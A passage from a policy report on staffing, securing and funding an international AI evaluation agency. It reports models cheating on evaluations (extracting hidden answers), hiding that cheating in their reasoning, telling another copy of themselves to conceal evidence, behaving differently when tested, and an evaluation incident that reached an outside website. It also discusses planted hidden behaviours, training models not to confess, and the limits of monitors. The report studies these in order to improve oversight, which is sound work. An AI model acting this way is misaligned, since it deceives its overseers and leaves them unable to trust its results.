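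AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm, but still treated it as serious. It no longer gives models open internet access by default in cyber tests, and it has strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its test systems. In October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work. AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

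Irregular, a private evaluator, had a separate incident that affected one outside website. According to OpenAI, Irregular paused the evaluations concerned, arranged for the affected parties to be told and added safeguards. With 30 major releases a year, a month without testing would leave an international agency with two or three unexamined models, so it should keep a second, separate test environment where unaffected work can continue. It should also decide in advance who can stop a test at night and who will compensate outsiders, since international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits.

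### How secure the agency would have to be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting a model's parameters. Each level should probably stop a stronger kind of attacker than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they might spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
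| SL2 | Skilled individual hackers | Weeks of work and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Months of work and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A year's work by about 100 people and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Years of work by about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion |

An agency that held unreleased frontier models should expect attacks from states, including some of its own members, so it would need at least SL4. The one guarded post and five security specialists in the earlier staffing estimate would probably not be enough. The agency could avoid much of the expense by putting its sealed racks inside a site that a developer or national laboratory already protects.

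Limiting how fast data can leave the facility would help against almost any thief. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, someone could copy a trillion-parameter model (1,000 GB) in 13 minutes. At 1 GB a day, it would take almost three years. The full text a model writes during 4,000 long attempts comes to about 16 GB, so under that limit testers would have to read most of it inside the facility.

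Most of the other precautions are ordinary ones. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, including stolen passwords, accidental leaks, access that continues after a project ends, and copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access the task requires, for a limited time. Their severity ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from a count of real incidents. Google supported the project. The study leaves out government regulators, which spies may target more than they do private evaluators.

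### Vetting and confidentiality

Background checks are a weak defence for an agency whose recruits come from rival countries, because each government would mostly be vetting its own citizens. The agency should assume that some staff may be spies. Suppose 20 people can each copy a model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being a spy. The chance that at least one of them is a spy is 18 per cent. If every sensitive action takes two people, a theft needs two spies, and the chance of having at least two is 1.7 per cent. Pairing people from different countries would reduce the risk further. These figures assume that no government places several spies at once. The risk that one might is another reason not to let one country fill a whole team.

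Developers will want to object to particular testers, such as someone who has just left a competitor. The agency could accept a few objections if the developer gives reasons, but an unlimited right to object would let a company reject every tester who understood its models.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality and a commission to settle disputes about leaks. An AI agency could copy both. It would also need a way to punish staff who leak, because international officials usually have immunity for what they do at work. The founding rules could commit the agency's head to waiving that immunity in serious cases.

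The rules must also specify who hears first about a dangerous finding. If a test reveals a flaw in software that hospitals use, a report to every member state could reach attackers before the hospitals have fixed the flaw. The agency could tell the AI developer and the software's maker at once, and give governments the technical details only after a fix is available. States might resent the delay, and some would suspect that the developer's own government had heard earlier. The agency could record who received each warning and when, and let an independent panel from several countries inspect the record.

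## Testing systems as capable as the people and tools testing them

Access to a model does not guarantee that the agency's staff will understand it. In 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described how quickly models were overtaking human experts in the fields AISI tests. Evaluators who know less than the model may misjudge its answers or fail to draw out some of its skills. Its behaviour in the test may also mislead them if it acts differently elsewhere. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

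### Failing to draw out a skill

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to work out by experimenting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent under the organisers' standard setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had solved any level beyond the first.

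ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings makes for a fair comparison. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but the agency needs to know what a determined user could get out of a model, so it should use the higher score. The setup that gets the higher score can also be cheaper. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a later model scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent for $19,000 on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

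OpenAI wanted a high score on these puzzles, so it had a strong reason to find the missing settings. A developer has much less reason to help if the test measures skill at making weapons. The agency should therefore ask each developer for its best scores and the setup that produced them. If the agency gets lower scores on the same tasks, its elicitation is too weak. If both get low scores, the model may still have the skill.

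Written guidance helps new evaluators avoid the worst mistakes. AISI has a checklist that covers prompts, tools and fixing obvious failures, and a working group for the parts of elicitation that rely more on intuition. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of AI institutes, has published advice on elicitation for outside evaluators. But no checklist can include a technique that nobody has discovered yet, and some skills appear only when testers allow much longer attempts. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's cyber tests only after using at least 10 million tokens.

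### Misjudging an answer

An evaluator can also credit a model with a success it did not earn. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

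| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative.

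Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of their runs on AISI's cyber tasks, with 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains. AISI's staff read records of the attempts before publishing a result, which slows the work.

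Some answers need an expert, or a model standing in for one, to mark them. McFadyen and colleagues could use a program to mark five of their seven benchmarks. For the other two, on medicine and expert knowledge, they used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than those they were testing. A weak model can apply a marking scheme written by doctors, but it would be little help with a question that no expert has answered.

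### Behaviour that changes during a test

Frontier models often recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently, which makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, because OpenAI would then probably have noticed worse tendencies too. If the next model misbehaves less, its training may have worked, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot determine which happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

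The problem is less severe for skills than for behaviour. Further training can restore a skill that a model is hiding, as AISI's exercise with underperforming models showed. No similar method reveals how a model will act when it believes nobody is watching. The best evidence is probably the record of its real work inside the company, which is another reason to place evaluators there.

### Where checking is easier than producing

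Testers don't always have to be as capable as the model, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem that few of the agency's evaluators could have solved. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in its language. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended one, but that is far less work than finding the proof.

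Working cyberattacks are nearly as easy to check, even for an evaluator who could not write one. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It records how far a model gets towards exploiting each flaw, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Research judgement is much harder to check. A proposed experiment may look sensible and turn out a year later to have been a waste of money. Even with AI assistants, specialists who examined research projects for sabotage could barely tell the sabotaged ones from the honest ones. For this reason, AISI singles out safety and security research as a field where successful cheating would be especially dangerous. Long-term effects are even harder to check. If a model advises a finance ministry, the results may take ten years to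 appear, and nobody will know what would have happened without the advice.

Being able to check answers easily also helps only when the model produces something to check. If the model fails, the agency still has to ask whether better elicitation would have changed the result.

### How fast models outgrow tests

The first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles lasted from 2019 to 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The second came out in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about ten times as long. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the second version's yearly contest rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. The third version lasted eight months before models became too good for it.

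| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Under 1% | Not tested |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 can still rank models on the standard setup, but it can no longer show the limits of the best ones.

The same thing has happened to tests of dangerous skills. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 per cent, according to Willison. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 42.4 per cent on a related test, ExploitGym.

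AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how fast models' cyber capabilities are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that trend too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and none takes more than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate the length of task that models can complete.

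A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before. AISI is now building harder simulations.

### How many test builders the agency needs

The earlier staffing estimate included four test builders in each of five risk areas, or 20 people. Whether that is enough depends on how long the tasks take, because people have to attempt them as well as AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two had to solve it. Those puzzles take about five minutes each. If two experts each attempted a 100-hour task, they would spend a total of five working weeks on it.

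Suppose the agency wants 20 long tasks in each risk area, averaging 40 hours, with the longest at about 100. That is seven times the 14 hours that the best models managed on AISI's cyber tasks with a generous token limit. Suppose also that each hour of task takes five hours of staff time: three to design and repair it, and two for a pair of experts to try it. The work for each area is

20 × 40 × 5 = 4,000 hours, or 100 person-weeks.

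If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, they will be able to complete the longest task in the current set, which is seven times as long as they can manage now, in about 13 months (log₂ 7 × 4.7). The tasks in the next set will then have to be seven times as long.

| Doubling time | Each set lasts | Builders for the first set | Builders for the next set |
|---|---|---|---|
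| 8 months | 22 months | 6 | 45 |
| 4.7 months | 13 months | 11 | 76 |
| 2.9 months | 8 months | 18 | 123 |

The fastest case uses another AISI finding, that the recent trend is about 60 per cent steeper when models get 50 million tokens per task.

Twenty builders could produce the first set at any of these speeds, but not the second, and the third would take hundreds of people. The agency cannot solve this by hiring, so it has to use its first year or two to find other ways of testing. Its builders could save some time by starting from the testing software that AISI developed over two years and has partly published.

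AI systems could write and try out many of the tasks, although the agency would have to check their work. It could also set more open problems whose solutions a computer can verify, since nobody has to solve those in advance. Or it could have one model attack a network while another defends it, so that the opponent improves along with the model under test. AISI already plans to add active defences to its simulated networks.

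If the agency used these methods, it would lose the comparison with human working time, which is easy to explain to a minister. It may lose that comparison anyway, since METR (2026) expects many tests based on human abilities to stop being useful as models get very good.

### What automated auditors can find

AI systems already do much of the reading of test records. An early AISI study covered 6,390 records of test attempts, and many such records are dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. AISI used a model as a monitor to look for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known cases the monitor missed.

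Suppose a large evaluation produces 4,000 records, 400 of which contain cheating. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest records would flag 540. At six minutes per record, people could read the flagged records in 54 hours, compared with 400 hours for the full set. But the monitor would miss 40 cases of cheating. If the model had honestly solved only 40 tasks, and every missed case counted as a success, the agency would report twice the true success rate. People should therefore read every apparent success and use the monitor to sort the failures.

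Looking for hidden behaviour is harder than looking for cheating. Some of the best evidence on how well AI auditors do it comes from AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and another AI model marked its guesses.

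The best tool's overall success rate was 58 per cent, but the rate varied widely with how the models had been trained. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. On models trained on conversations it helped much less, and most of the benefit disappeared after the stronger training. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour, if either, resembles one that arises by accident in a frontier model. The agency therefore could not treat a tool's success rate on planted behaviours as its chance of finding a real one.

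Different tools also help detect different behaviours. Petri, an automated tool that develops short instructions into long conversations, lowered the auditor's overall success rate from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. But the auditor identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's records, compared with 17 using chat alone. It identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 using chat alone. The agency would do better to run several tools than to choose the one with the best average.

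All these audits tested models much weaker than today's frontier models, so they provide little evidence of how well auditing works when the model is as capable as the auditor.

### Whose model should do the auditing

The auditor in that study was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They used it on models built from Meta's Llama, so Anthropic was not auditing Claude. If the agency used Claude to audit Claude, it would depend on one company for both the auditor and the model being audited. The company could change the auditor between tests, and two models with similar training might overlook the same problems.

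A model might also protect a copy of itself. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to tell another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

| Auditor | Ability | Who could change or withdraw it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer's model | About equal | The rival | The rival could see records from an unreleased competitor |
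| An open-weight model | Some months behind | Nobody, once the agency has a copy | It may miss what a stronger model can hide |
| A model the agency trains from scratch | Far behind on any likely budget | Nobody | Hundreds of millions of dollars to match the frontier |

Open-weight models are the most practical choice for routine work. In July 2026, AISI found that the best ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, an auditing model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as the newest models can. That may well be enough for reading records and for checking answers that are easier to check than to produce.

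The lag could be longer. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested its skill at writing exploits. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight auditor would be seven to ten months behind the model the agency most needs to see.

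The agency could narrow the gap by training an open-weight model further for auditing, which would cost closer to $100,000 than to the price of a frontier model. For the hardest cases, it could add a rival's model if the rival agreed to run it in a sealed facility and have no access to the records. Before each major evaluation, the agency should test both models on newly planted flaws. People should examine any case where the two disagree.

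### Reviewing a safety case instead

The agency could also make the developer prove that its model is safe, and review that proof, known as a safety case. Under the earlier assumptions, testing a model in all five risk areas takes 40 person-weeks and reviewing a safety case takes eight. With 30 models a year, reviewing safety cases instead of testing would save 960 person-weeks, or the work of about 23 evaluators.

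*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Judging three of the main assumptions takes different kinds of expertise.

| What the developer has to justify | Who could judge it |
|---|---|
| It has considered every serious way the model could cause harm | Weapons and security specialists, and researchers who study how models go wrong |
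| Its test tasks are a fair substitute for the real thing | People who have done the real work, such as laboratory scientists |
| Its testers drew out the model's full ability | Evaluators with recent practice in elicitation |

If reviewers are 90 per cent sure of each of the three assumptions, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 73 per cent sure that all are true (0.9³). *Declare and Justify* concedes that developers cannot yet justify many such assumptions well, but still calls for development to stop when the justification is inadequate. Applied strictly, that rule might halt most work on frontier models, so governments would probably start with something milder, such as limits on who may use the model.

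METR's work shows how a reviewer can reason when tests are inconclusive. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR took the trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete and extended it by six months. It then asked whether a model with those abilities could cause particular kinds of catastrophe. Cheating spoiled its measurement of the later GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

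That conclusion seems reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the company under review. OpenAI could also have legally blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency would need the right to see the raw results and repeat some of the tests. Suppose a safety case rests on 20 test results, two of which are wrong. If the agency repeats five of the tests at random, it has a 45 per cent chance of catching at least one error. If it repeats ten, the chance is 76 per cent. It could improve the odds by starting with the results the safety case depends on most.

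Safety cases will also get harder to review. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks offensive cyber skills. A developer whose model scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench can no longer make that argument. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not misuse its skills. Reviewers then have to predict what attackers will invent and how the model will behave outside a test, and they can infer little about either from a record of tasks the model failed.

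The agency's six reviewers should keep their knowledge of elicitation current by testing new models alongside the evaluators for several weeks a year. If review replaces most of the agency's own testing, the agency should move some evaluators into review rather than cut their posts.

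## Funding the agency: a worked budget

Based on the estimates so far, an international AI agency would need about 250 staff, 100 of them technical, and would spend $1 million, $23 million or $146 million a year on compute. The next table shows what the staff would cost at starting pay on the UN scale in Vienna.

| Staff | People | Average pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading experts (P-5) | 20 | $156,900 | $3.1m |
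| Other technical staff (half P-3, half P-4) | 80 | $119,650 | $9.6m |
| Directors (D-1) | 10 | $179,400 | $1.8m |
| Lawyers, policy advisers, translators (half P-3, half P-4) | 60 | $119,650 | $7.2m |
| Locally hired support staff | 80 | $60,000 | $4.8m |
| Pensions, health insurance, family benefits, moving costs and pay rises | | Half of the above | $13.2m |
| *Total* | *250* | *$159,000* | *$39.7m* |

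The support pay and the final 50 per cent are rough assumptions. IFP's figure of $350,000 per post would bring the total to $87.5 million, but that figure covers overheads as well as pay, and almost a third of this agency's staff would be on local support salaries. Posting all 100 technical staff to San Francisco would add about $2 million to their combined pay.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) is a useful guide to the other costs. For every €100 the IAEA spends on staff, it spends about €11 on its shared headquarters, €16 on equipment, contractors and consultants, €6 on travel and €1 on training. At those ratios the AI agency would need $4.4 million for offices, $6.3 million for equipment and outside help, $2.2 million for travel and $0.4 million for training.

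Some of these figures are too low for an AI agency. Its testers would spend weeks at a time at developers' sites, so the budget below allows $3 million for travel. It allows $1 million for training, because examiners have to replace their test models every year. Protecting unreleased models from state hackers would take perhaps 15 contract guards, ten more security specialists and secure rooms costing $20 million, which the agency could pay for over ten years. Together, these add $5.3 million a year to the cost of the offices.

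| | Low compute | Middle compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $39.7m | $39.7m | $39.7m |
| Allowance for the 20 leading experts | $1.9m | $1.9m | $1.9m |
| Compute | $1m | $23m | $146m |
| Secure premises | $9.7m | $9.7m | $9.7m |
| Equipment, contractors and consultants | $6.3m | $6.3m | $6.3m |
| Travel | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Training | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| *Total a year* | *$63m* | *$85m* | *$208m* |

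On the middle budget, staff account for 47 per cent of spending and compute for 27 per cent. On the high budget, compute accounts for 70 per cent, so even a large error in the salary estimates would have little effect on the total.

The training line would be much bigger if the agency ran the two-year course described earlier. Paying 72 trainees at P-2 and 18 supervisors at P-5, with the same benefits, would cost about $13 million a year. The IAEA avoids much of this kind of expense because the United States pays for its inspectors' course at Los Alamos.

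### Paying 50 specialists $1 million each

Paying 50 people $1 million each would cost $50 million. If they are the 20 leading experts and 30 others at P-4, the budget already includes about $9 million for their pay. The extra $41 million would raise the middle budget by almost half, to $126 million.

The agency could match a $1 million package in San Francisco with about $460,000 tax-free in Vienna. Doing this for 50 people would add only $14 million to the budget, while moving from the middle compute budget to the high one would add $123 million. Governments that could afford the high compute budget could easily afford the 50 specialists. Their main reason for refusing would be that an evaluator would earn far more than the head of the agency.

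### Comparison with real budgets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an annual budget of €83 million, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The AI agency's middle budget would be slightly smaller. The multiples below use exchange rates of $1.15 to the euro, $1.35 to the pound and $1.25 to the Swiss franc.

| Budget | Amount | Multiple of the agency's $85m |
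|---|---|---|
| AISI, yearly | £66m | 1.1 |
| OPCW, yearly | €83m | 1.1 |
| IAEA nuclear verification, 2026 | €171.4m | 2.3 |
| IAEA regular budget, 2026 | €442.1m | 6 |
| CERN, member states' yearly contributions | About CHF 1.2bn | 18 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10bn | Almost 120 |

GAO reported that verification took $161 million of the IAEA's $417.9 million regular budget in 2022, and its share is about the same now. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024. Dividing this year's verification budget by that number gives roughly €57,000 per activity. The AI agency would spend $560,000 for each of its 150 evaluations, although that figure also covers its inspections and other work.

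Most governments could find $85 million, so the bigger difficulty is getting them to pay it every year, on time and without conditions.

### How a fixed budget limits hiring

In the 1980s a group of large, mostly Western contributors began pressing UN bodies to accept "zero real growth", budgets that rise only with inflation. The demand later became zero nominal growth, with no rise at all (Pearls and Irritations, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, 2026). The IAEA proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, which meant a 3.8 per cent increase each year. Its members agreed to zero nominal growth instead, cutting €51 million from the two-year plan. The G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, objected that the freeze in 2027 amounts to another 3.8 per cent cut.

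The same freeze would cost the AI agency $3.2 million in its first year, equal to the pay and benefits of 20 people. Rising compute costs could create a larger shortfall. The middle budget includes $9 million for long tests, and the cost of testing models on the hardest tasks they can complete may rise to 1.7 to 3 times its current level in a year. Under a frozen budget, the agency would have to find another $6 million to $18 million, or the cost of about 40 to 113 posts.

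The IAEA's director general has also capped staff costs at 75 per cent of the operating budget, and they are already at 74 per cent, which leaves room for about €3 million more. A similar cap would rarely matter to an AI agency with a large compute bill, but on the low budget, staff and allowances would take two-thirds of the money.

A tight budget has delayed recruitment at the IAEA and left more posts empty. Money also affects where the IAEA looks for candidates. According to *Personnel* (2025), the IAEA sends recruiters abroad only if a member state invites them and pays, or as part of a meeting the IAEA is already sponsoring. The countries whose citizens most need encouragement to apply may be the least likely to offer to host and pay for recruiters.

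Donations cannot fill empty inspector posts, because the IAEA pays its inspectors only from the regular budget. The agency may therefore be able to buy a new detector but not hire someone to use it. In 2026 the regular budget covered €172 million of the verification programme's needs and left €51 million uncovered. Nuclear security depends much more heavily on donations. The regular budget provides only €7 million of the about €50 million the IAEA wants to spend on it.

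### Late and withheld payments in 2025 and 2026

An approved budget is no use until members pay. The IAEA faced what it called "unprecedented liquidity challenges" in 2023 and recovered in 2024, but it had liquidity problems again by November 2025, when its director general told the board about delayed contributions. The EU (2025) replied that all its member states had paid in full.

By May 2026, members owed the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of what it had charged them for 2025 (EU, 2026). The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reports that in June the IAEA had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, and that more than half its members had not paid. Its savings already included cuts to staff benefits. Pearls and Irritations attributes the crisis mainly to the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the budget. If they owed the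 same share of the AI agency's budget and paid nothing for a year, the agency would be $38 million short, an amount almost equal to its entire payroll.

The OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget in November, largely because of unpaid American dues, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The State Department had said that such work directly advances US security, but Washington still reportedly limited its funding for two verification agencies (Stricker 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). An AI agency therefore cannot assume that a government that considers inspections useful will pay for them.

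The United Nations cut 2,900 posts in its 2026 budget, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In July its finance chief said it had no cash beyond August. The United States owed it about $2 billion from earlier years, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). The US later planned to pay $725 million of its debt (The Jerusalem Post, *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*). Until June, the UN also had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in (UN News, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). The AI agency's financial rules should not include a similar requirement.

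### Four sources of money

| Source | How soon it could start | How stable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Years, if states must first ratify a treaty | Good, unless a large member withholds |
| Voluntary gifts | Months | Poor |
| Endowment | Slow to raise, quick to use | Very good for salaries, poor for compute |
| Fees on developers | After a law or treaty requires them | Good if annual, poor if charged per test |

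*Assessed contributions* are compulsory dues. The IAEA bases each country's share on its national income, then adjusts for debt and population. The United States contributed $105 million in 2022, a quarter of the regular budget. The only penalty for not paying is that members more than two years behind lose their vote. A large payer can therefore put pressure on the agency by withholding a year's dues without losing its vote.

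*Voluntary gifts* would get the agency started soonest, since a few governments could pay for the first 50 staff while others were still negotiating. But gifts are a poor way to fund permanent evaluators, because it is hard to offer three-year contracts on one-year gifts, and a donor who dislikes a report can decline to renew. Paid projects, like those ECMWF does for the European Union, could add to the gifts, but they would make the agency depend on a few customers.

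*An endowment* would give the agency the most independence. If the agency spent 4 per cent of it each year, it would need a fund of $2.1 billion to cover the middle budget, or about $1 billion to cover only staff and allowances. That is less than half a per cent of the value of Anthropic employees' shares at its flotation. Some of those employees might well want to give, but the agency would have to sell any donated shares at once. Investment returns are unlikely to keep up with the cost of testing, so it would make more sense to endow the salaries and pay for compute some other way.

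*Fees on developers* have a good precedent in the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new medicines for the EU. Around nine-tenths of its income comes from drug companies' fees, and it passes part of the money to the national authorities whose experts do much of the assessment. An AI agency that relied on national institutes could pay them the same way. By contrast, the IAEA expects to recover only €1.5 million in 2026 under its safeguards agreements, less than 1 per cent of its verification budget.

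The middle budget comes to $2.8 million per model if spread over 30 models, less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. A leading developer would barely notice this, but a university or small company might, so fees should rise with revenue or training compute. Fees should also be annual, because if the number of releases halved, income from per-test fees would halve too, while the agency's headcount would fall by only a fifth on the earlier estimate.

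Companies pay the EMA because they cannot sell many kinds of medicine across the EU without its assessment. The AI agency would need comparable power over market access, and has no obvious way of getting it quickly. Critics of the EMA worry that it depends on the industry it regulates. Fixed fees reduce that danger if a developer owes the same amount whether its model passes or fails and cannot choose who tests it.

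The agency would probably do best to start with voluntary contributions that governments pledge for several years, then pay permanent staff from assessed contributions and charge developers for compute. These fees could rise with the cost of testing without a new vote in every parliament.

### If the largest payer leaves

Suppose the largest member supplies a quarter of the middle budget, or $21 million, and withdraws. The agency would have to cut 133 posts to save that much on staff. If everyone has a three-year contract, about 83 contracts end each year, so a complete hiring freeze would take 19 months to close the gap. By then the accumulated shortfall would be about $17 million. Staff would also leave in the order their contracts ended, including evaluators the agency could not replace.

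A reserve would give the agency time to choose. The EU (2026) supports raising the IAEA's reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget. The same share of the AI agency's budget would be $7 million, enough to cover four months of missed payments from a member that owes a quarter of the budget. The agency should aim for at least $17 million. It could also require members to give a year's notice and pay during that year, though judging by the last two years, some would not comply.

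Cutting compute would be faster because a cloud contract is easier to end than a job, so managers would be tempted to do it first. Moving from the middle budget to the low one would save $22 million, enough to cover the whole loss. The agency would keep all its testers but could no longer give a model enough time to complete a day-long cyber task, so its reports would make models look safer than they are.

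The agency's funding may end before its leases and equipment contracts do. When Britain left the EU, the EMA had to move from London to Amsterdam, and it is still responsible for a London office lease that runs until 2039. The AI agency should therefore keep its leases and chip contracts short, and put its own racks outside the country that pays the most. It should also save for retired staff from the beginning. The IAEA has set nothing aside for its pensioners' health insurance, a liability of €409 million at the end of 2023. When members leave an organisation, those that remain have to cover such debts.

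If the United States left the agency, other governments could replace the $21 million but not the US secondees or chip licences. American developers might also stop giving the agency access to their models.
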